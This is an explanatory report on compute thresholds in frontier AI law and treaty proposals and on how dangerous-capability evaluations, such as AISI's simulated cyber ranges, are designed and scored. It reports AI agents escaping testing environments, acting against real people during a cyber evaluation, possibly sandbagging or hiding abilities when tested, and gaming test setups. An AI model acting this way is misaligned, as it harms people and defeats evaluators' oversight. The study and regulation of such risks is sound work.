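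In principle, developers can therefore correct a false positive and the Commission can correct a false negative. The Commission's procedure is weaker, however, because developers have to notify it only of models above the threshold. It must find models below the threshold and gather the evidence itself, usually after release. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed a large gain in mathematical reasoning but used about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, so only designation could bring a model like it into the category.

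#### The American states

California's law has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties of each. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large one must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it yearly, and every three months send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models.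 Fines for large developers can reach $1 million per violation.

The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, which must describe them publicly and can be fined for false statements about its compliance. Illinois also requires outside auditors. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the three state laws as a national standard in practice, because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

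Changing the compute threshold is harder in California than in the EU, where the Commission can amend it by a separate legal act. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed models below the threshold from the bill and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

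The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the statutory criteria for the department to consider in a definition. They include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour training compute over capability tests. The department must also take account of technological developments and the scientific literature, which may lead it to favour capability tests instead.

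### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but defend using it to decide which models get a closer look. They conclude that it should generally not determine which safeguards those models need. In general, they argue, a crude proxy should trigger inexpensive requirements that a regulator can easily reverse, while a more precise one can support requirements that are expensive and hard to reverse. Stricter requirements should also have a higher threshold.

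Under this scheme, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold notifies the regulator, evaluates the model and assesses its risks. The results determine the safeguards, for example through capability thresholds. The compute threshold is used to identify which models the regulator should watch and to make companies spend enough on finding out what their models can do.

Heim and Koessler allow an exception for precautions that are useless if taken late. A thief who copies a model during training can keep it permanently, so a developer should secure a large training run before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be. If the model later proves harmless, the regulator should let the developer drop the precautions.

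Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a fuller ecological assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each threshold excludes many cases that are unlikely to matter, although neither measures harm.

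Training compute also correlates with a developer's ability to pay for compliance. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, so a threshold at these levels exempts most universities and small firms. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and the number of operations a dollar buys was doubling about every two years.

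They would not base every AI rule on training compute. Discrimination in hiring depends mainly on how an employer uses a system, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. For these harms, they favour rules on particular uses or on all general-purpose models.

Heim and Koessler judged that the EU's law and the US executive order mostly used compute as a filter to select models for a closer look, and that Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds misrepresented those rules. They are largely right about the EU, where the law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce systemic risk but does not prescribe how. In California, the closer look consists mainly of the developer's own assessment. Because a filter's usefulness depends on the examination that follows, the Illinois audits may matter more than the exact number of operations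 at which a threshold is set.

### A threshold as a screening test

How well a compute threshold works as a screening test depends on the share of hazardous models it flags and the share of flagged models that are not hazardous.

Suppose 20 of 200 models are hazardous, and a threshold flags 30 models, 15 of which are hazardous. The threshold identifies 75% of the hazardous models, and half of the models it flags are false alarms. The table compares this threshold with a higher and a lower one, also using invented numbers.

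| Threshold | Models flagged | Hazardous models flagged | Share of hazards found | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10 | 8 | 40% | 20% |
| Original | 30 | 15 | 75% | 50% |
| Lower | 80 | 19 | 95% | 76% |

Lowering the original threshold catches four more hazardous models and adds 46 false alarms, or 11.5 for each extra hazardous model. The change is worthwhile if missing a hazardous model does more than 11.5 times as much damage as flagging a harmless one. A regulator worried about a pandemic might accept far more false alarms per hazardous model if flagging requires only a form and a few tests.

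The share of false alarms also depends on how common hazardous models are. When they are very rare, even a good filter mostly flags harmless models. Suppose only 2 of the 200 models were hazardous, and the original threshold still flagged 75% of hazardous models and one in twelve harmless ones. On average it would flag 1.5 hazardous and 16.5 harmless models, so about 92% of its flags would be false alarms.

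A second stage of testing can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose capability tests on the 30 flagged models correctly identify 14 of the 15 hazardous ones and wrongly classify 3 of the 15 harmless ones as hazardous. The regulator is left with 17 models, and the share of false alarms falls from 50% to 18%. But the two stages together find only 14 of the 20 hazardous models, or 70%. Even perfect tests would miss the five hazardous models below the threshold, because only flagged models are tested.

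The main weakness of Heim and Koessler's scheme is that hazardous models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. This weakness grows as methods improve, because developers can build such models with less compute. Meanwhile, larger budgets and cheaper chips push more models above the threshold. The regulator may have more models to examine and still miss a larger share of the dangerous ones.

### How many models each threshold will cover

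Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning started by projecting the total compute used for AI. Training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and investment projected that all AI computing would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which produced a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that training released models would take 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments, running models and other uses.

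Next, they divided each year's training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The largest model in their data for 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of that year's training compute, and those in the next tenfold range down used about 9%. For future years, they varied the largest run's share of the total from 5% to 50%. The simulation then drew models at random from each size range until it had used up the compute for that range, and counted the models above each threshold.

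The results are sensitive to these assumptions, and Kumar and Manning say that the relative weight of the two growth rates was subjective. The database also includes only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones, so the medians are probably too low, especially for models well below the frontier. But not every model above a threshold falls under the corresponding law. For example, the count includes models released only in China and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose. It omits models modified by other companies, some of which may count as separate models under the law.

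Evidence from 2026 suggests that the forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP may be too high. Mondaq reported in its article on the Illinois law that only a handful of models exceeded that threshold, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even these figures may be too high if other developers have also kept most of their models below 10²⁶ FLOP, as McCandlish says Anthropic did in 2026. The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is less likely to be too high for this reason. A regulator in Brussels should expect its workload to grow several times over in a few years, and Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more models than the year before.

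#### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, a workload that a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for.

A moving threshold has the disadvantage of following other developers' spending rather than danger. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, which used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ can help someone design a weapon. That model is above the threshold of 2 × 10²⁵. If another company then completes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁵ and similar models are no longer covered, though they are just as dangerous. Developers would also need to know their rivals'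 training compute, which is mostly secret, to find out whether the rule applied to them.

A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to study the newest models and get early warning of what they can do. It works poorly for controlling a known dangerous capability, because models with that capability become cheaper to train while the threshold rises.

### The American dispute over 10²⁵

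Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a national law covering any developer that builds models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic wrote that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability might make sense later.

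In October, Politico reported details of a draft bill, which CNA repeated in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to periodic evaluation by outside organisations registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one of these ways.

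This design follows the first-filter principle closely. The government would use compute and money to choose whom to examine, but a court's ability to stop a particular model would depend on evidence about that model. The bill would also override some state laws on the same subjects, which makes its threshold more important.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed compute threshold. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that 10²⁵ FLOP was about a hundredth of the compute used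 to train leading models, and argued that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones.

He is right that a startup can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a run costs about $14 million, a tenth of the earlier estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips. If the price of computation keeps halving about every two years, the same run will cost under $4 million in four years. With no other condition, the threshold would cover a growing number of small firms.

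The second condition in Anthropic's framework, a financial test, largely answers this objection. A firm that spends $14 million on a training run is far below $1 billion in yearly research spending, and few startups earn $500 million a year from AI. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local relations, told WIRED in discussing the company's proposals for the states that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold. The objection would be strong again if Congress kept the compute figure but dropped or weakened the financial test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes that test to the June framework and describes the bill as an early, private draft.

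Sacks's comparison with 10²⁷ FLOP is also open to doubt. McCandlish says that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that some advanced the frontier. If so, a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss models that compete with the best. This is the strongest reason to prefer the lower figure. It also applies to the three state laws, which would not count those models as frontier models. The models' developers may still be covered because of a single larger model, but many duties, such as the transparency report before release, apply model by model.

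Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They objected to its limits on government action, which a lower compute threshold would not change. It would bring more models under examination without giving anyone more power to act on the results. Anthropic said that it would revise the draft. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

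#### California's report of November 2026

California published its own proposals on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

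Whether the standards would apply to models below 10²⁶ operations depends on which companies would have to meet them. The governor's office says that "all AI companies" must follow them. Read literally, this would cover developers who have never trained a model above the threshold. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes them as minimum standards for every large frontier company. On that reading, a model below the threshold would be covered only if its developer also had one above it, unless the legislature changed the definition. The proposals are not law, and the Department of Technology's recommendations on the definition are a separate process.

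### Triggers other than training compute

#### The developer's money

A rule can apply to companies instead of models. Revenue and research spending appear in a company's accounts, and they do not change when the company splits a training run or finds a more efficient method. Such a rule can also cover everything a company builds, including small models and models it uses only internally.

Each financial measure leaves out some developers. A revenue test excludes a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing, and California's test covers only the previous calendar year. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would include such a laboratory. A Californian ballot proposal, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of scale: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised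 for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI products, training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 500 staff working on AI. The proposal adds a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

The way a law combines its tests matters as much as the thresholds it sets. A law that applies only to developers above both a compute and a revenue threshold covers fewer harmless firms, but it misses every hazardous model that falls below either threshold. Requiring only one of the two misses fewer hazardous models and covers more harmless firms. Anthropic's framework lowers the compute threshold, which captures more hazardous models, and then uses a financial test to exclude small firms. It would therefore not cover a small company that distils a dangerous model from a larger one.

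California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered models fine-tuned from them if the fine-tuning used enough compute and cost more than $10 million. The dollar amounts would have been adjusted for inflation each year (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*), though chip prices were moving much faster than consumer prices. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it targeted all large models instead of high-risk models of every size (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*).

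#### Capability and official judgement

The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but contains no compute figure. According to Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models the scheme covers.

Officials who can use test results can respond to a small but dangerous model and exempt a large but harmless one. An intelligence agency may also know things about hacking that it cannot publish. But a rule based on measured capability can take effect only after a model is trained. If the tests are secret, developers cannot predict the result and outsiders cannot check it. These drawbacks are tolerable in a voluntary scheme but harder to accept in one with penalties.

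The EU's Annex XIII shows how a law can combine compute thresholds with benchmark results. The compute presumption gives early notice, and benchmark results are one of the grounds for adding models that the presumption missed. Choosing the benchmark is the hard part, because a fixed score on a public test soon becomes easy for ordinary models to reach.

#### The share of compute used for AI research

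California's November proposals include a different kind of compute limit, a possible cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems that do AI research. Companies would report every three months how they divide their computing power, including that share, and the state could impose the cap if it judged the risk unacceptable. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement.

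Such a cap would restrict the process that makes training more efficient, which a threshold on a single training run cannot do. But it would be difficult to define, and Wiblin notes that companies might relabel AI research as something else. He adds that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, left the cap out when he named the parts of the plan he welcomed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports growing interest in the subject in Congress, where a revised FRONTIER Act adds self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

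### Treaty proposals

No treaty limits training compute, but several groups have proposed one. Their numbers range from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 100,000.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest detailed draft. The institute has long warned of human extinction from AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only if they declared them and accepted monitoring, much as they would under a licence. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

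A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit repeating many training runs that are now years old. Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times that much compute, and DeepSeek-V3 used about three times. A run the size of Chinchilla, from 2022, would be legal if monitored. The draft would let people keep using existing models, so it is meant to stop progress without removing today's products.

The draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily but could hardly reach the upper one with that cluster alone. The monitoring rule helps enforce the compute limits because inspectors can count chips even where they cannot see what the chips are computing.

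At the other end, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), along with a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on how fast a system may run, equal to the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. When he wrote, no known training run had reached 10²⁷ FLOP, so his ceiling would have left current products alone and blocked the next large increases in scale. The institute's draft is stricter, to leave a margin for better methods and for mistakes about where the danger begins.

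#### Why set the limit before a model exists

One reason people who fear a global catastrophe prefer a limit on training over a test of the finished model is that harm may come before release. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them, and the governor's summary of California's report refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. A rule that applies at release would have come too late to prevent these. A model could also be stolen before release, and nobody can recall a copy.

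Supporters of compute limits also doubt that tests would be reliable for the systems they fear most. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. A limit on compute works even if nobody knows how to measure the danger. The objection to testing is weaker for today's models, which testers have repeatedly caught doing dangerous things, than for much more capable ones.

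Compute thresholds may also be easier for rival states to verify, because a government that would never let foreign inspectors examine its best model might let them count its chips. Training compute gives advance notice too, because a large run needs a data centre, a great deal of electricity and usually weeks or months of work.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a missed model could do. In the invented example, lowering the threshold added 11.5 false alarms for each extra hazard found. People who believe that one missed model could kill everyone will accept thousands, even when each false alarm means banning a model that would have been useful, but people who think extinction is very unlikely, or expect compute to predict it poorly, will not. Much of the disagreement over treaties comes from these estimates of the danger rather than from the technical properties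 of compute.

A ban conflicts with Heim and Koessler's principle because it attaches the most final requirement to a crude proxy. Developers cannot show that a model is safe if nobody may train it, so regulators would have no second stage in which to correct the threshold's false alarms. One could defend a ban as a precaution that governments would lift once the danger had passed, but the evidence for lifting it would have to come from smaller models or from theory.

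The most serious practical problem is that better training methods reduce the compute a given capability requires. Even at the slowest estimated rate of progress, a capability that takes ten times the institute's limit when the treaty begins will take less than the limit in a little over two years. The draft therefore allows the parties to lower the limits and also restricts research into more efficient training. That research needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run and is much harder to detect. Aguirre's higher ceiling is more exposed to this problem because it allows the large experiments that produce many of the improvements.

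Most current political proposals stop short of a compute ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. It would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, and might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Amodei rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". To enforce such a law before training begins, officials would need a measurable way to predict how powerful a model will be, and training compute is the most obvious candidate.

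## How a dangerous-capability evaluation is built and scored

Once a compute threshold has flagged a model, the usual way to find out what it can do is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early suite of these evaluations in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading to new computers without help, and reasoning about themselves, and found no strong dangerous capabilities.

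The tasks have since become much harder, but evaluators still follow roughly the same steps. They decide who might cause what harm, break the harm into stages, and turn the hard stages into tasks that are safe to run. Then they get the best performance they can from the model, score its runs, and compare the score with a threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, followed most of these steps for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

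### From a threat to a task

A threat model describes an attacker, the harm they intend, and the help they would need. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two threat models for biology. The High level concerns novices who want to create known threats. OpenAI assumes they mainly lack laboratory skill, including practical knowledge that experts seldom write down, so it tests whether a model can find faults in laboratory procedures. The Critical level mainly concerns experts who want to create something new and highly dangerous. OpenAI assumes that design is one of their main obstacles, so it tests how well a model predicts the behaviour of altered proteins and viruses. If OpenAI has misjudged the obstacle, a model could do badly on these tests and still help a real attacker with the stage they are stuck on.

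For cyberattacks, evaluators can draw an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it below, along with the conditions each step requires. The security company Irregular used such trees to build the attack scenarios described in *CyScenarioBench*. Irregular had found that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks or recover from their own mistakes. Testing each skill separately would overstate how well such a model could carry out a whole attack.

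In The Last Ones, an attacker who already has access to a small company's network leaves the rest of the attack to the model, which has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. Along the way, the model has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine, and work out how some of the software works without seeing its source code.

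AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours, but such figures are approximate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, for its separate suite of shorter hacking tasks, experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and the other durations are expert estimates. Even the timed figures depend on how fast the expert works. The 20 hours are best read as a rough measure of the labour an attacker would save.

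Evaluators cannot ask a model to rob a real company or make a pathogen, so they use isolated networks and harmless substitutes. One of OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests, for example, uses viruses that infect only bacteria. But isolation can fail. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents (models that act through software tools) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October. These precautions make the tests less realistic, since a model without internet access cannot look things up as an attacker's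 model could.

### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest tests, and evaluators can give the same questions to human experts. On AISI's own sets, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and the best models are now far above the biology figure. OpenAI uses four sets for its High level in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for Astra, the model it released in September:

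| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the set on unwritten knowledge, OpenAI instead took the experts' most common answer to each question and scored those answers together.

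A large question set gives a fairly precise score. With 322 questions, the random choice of questions adds an error of about 5 percentage points either way, compared with about 12 points for 60 questions. How refusals are scored can matter more. On the set about unwritten knowledge, Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and above it if they count as correct. Counting them as correct assumes the model could have answered those questions, which makes sense if the aim is to show that a model is not dangerous. The nonprofit SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, and gave a pre-release version of Astra 57.8% on its virology test.

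Because written tests are weak evidence of practical skill, evaluators also set agent tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, which proves that the attack worked. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025 (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Each exercise still tests a few skills in isolation.

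Evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges, such as The Last Ones, to test whether a model can combine these skills over many hours. Ranges take months to build, so evaluators have only a few, and a model's success on one is limited evidence that it would succeed on others.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model without a fixed list of questions. They can follow up on a surprising answer and judge whether it would work in practice. For example, a version of Astra trained not to refuse gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test about evading biosecurity screening. The experts who reviewed the answer doubted its efficiency and reliability, so its practical value remained uncertain, which an automatic score would not have shown. But results depend on who the experts are and how long they spend, which makes it hard to compare models tested a year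 apart.

None of these methods measures uplift, which requires a trial of people working with and without a model, such as the 157-participant trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have had poor tools or too little time, so evaluators try to elicit its best performance. For The Last Ones, AISI used a simple agent program in which the model reasons, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. The model had Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and some more specialised software. It could use up to 100 million tokens per run. When its context filled up, the program replaced the earlier work with a summary so the model could continue.

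Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. AISI later tested a newer version of the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that this version's progress levelled off before the limit, with most but not all milestones complete. More tokens alone would probably not have helped it much, but a better agent program might have. The study deliberately used only simple methods, so its results are a lower bound.

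To track trends, AISI limits each task in its suite of shorter exercises to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but it understates what all of them can do, especially the newest. A regulator should not take a low score from such a test as evidence that a model is safe.

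Testers often switch off a model's safeguards or use a version trained without refusals. The results then show how much the model could help someone who stole it or got around its protections, which is more than it would help ordinary users. The model may still be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test.

### Scoring ten runs

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32. AISI later reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

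Small gains at each step greatly increase the share of runs a model completes, just as small gains in per-token accuracy matter greatly when an answer earns credit only if every token is right. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that passed each step 96.3% of the time would complete 30% of its runs, and one that passed each step 98.4% of the time would complete 60%.

Ten runs are too few for a precise success rate. Suppose that each run succeeds with the same probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance of exactly k successes in ten is then

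P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of p at which a result at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the value at which a result at least as low would have a 2.5% chance.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
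| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap a good deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, the newer one would still get six or more of the 9 successes in 20 runs about 18% of the time by chance. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides stronger evidence of improvement. The earlier version could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

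Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its full-length attempts at The Last Ones, but its true success rate may still be well above zero. A model with success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten straight failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, an attacker who could try five times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, as long as failed attempts did not alert anyone. AISI would need 59 straight failures to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

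These calculations assume that the runs are independent. They would overstate the precision if, for example, a software fault affected several runs at once. More importantly, all ten runs used the same network, The Last Ones, so the interval covers only the variation between runs on that network. More runs would not reduce the uncertainty about how it differs from other companies' networks.

### Ruling a capability in or out

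One success can be enough to show that a model has an ability. Mythos Preview completed the attack in The Last Ones three times, which shows that it can carry out the attack. Evaluators still have to check that the model succeeded in the way they intended. On one of OpenAI's exploit tests, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control. In a biology test, a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name, and some versions of the model inferred from this that each question had only one right answer.

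A success also shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. An attack that worked in AISI's simulation might still fail within minutes at a well-run bank. The simulation gave the model initial access to a weak network with a deliberately planted route to the goal. It had no security staff trying to stop the attack, few of the defensive tools that many companies use, and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

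To rule an ability out, evaluators need strong elicitation, enough runs, and a task easier than the real harm, so that a model that fails the task would very probably fail at the harm too. OpenAI applies this reasoning in a test on SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model sees laboratory measurements for about half of 411 altered versions of the protein and predicts the rest. Designing a new biological threat would be much more open-ended, so OpenAI takes a low score as a sign that the model lacks that ability. Astra's best score was 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. This reasoning works only if the two tasks depend on the same skill, and a model might predict protein measurements poorly but be good at some other part of designing a pathogen.

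The Last Ones range was easier than attacking a defended company, so models that failed it repeatedly would probably have failed against a harder target. This made it well suited to ruling abilities out. Once a model had succeeded, the range could no longer be used for this purpose.

Failure at an early stage can also hide ability at a later one. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office computers, so it never reached the industrial part. AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Testers could test for that ability by starting some runs beyond the stage where the model gets stuck.

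### A harder range

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two had done so. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Its computers have automated protection and, unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route. The model had to take control of the research network by obtaining the administrator's scrambled password.

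Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 74% to 100% for 12 of 12 and 72% to 100% for 11 of 11, so there is little doubt that both models could reliably solve the range as AISI set it up.

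However, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login details. Every run had this advantage, so the interval cannot be used to estimate how often the models would succeed without it. AISI plans to correct the fault and test starting points both inside and outside the network.

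Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the range differed from a real company's network. Nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The range also had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but the lack of old equipment probably left the models fewer ways in. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

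Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that evaluations now need human defenders who detect and counter attacks, because simpler settings are no longer hard enough for current models. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

Building a realistic network and staffing its defence costs far more than repeating the test. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 and took about 15 hours. At that price, the 59 runs needed to lower the bound after repeated failures would cost about $10,000, though failed runs may cost more because they tend to use up their whole token budget.

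### From scores to decisions

Developers compare evaluation results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability above which their policies require specific safeguards. The thresholds are usually described in words, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores fits the description.

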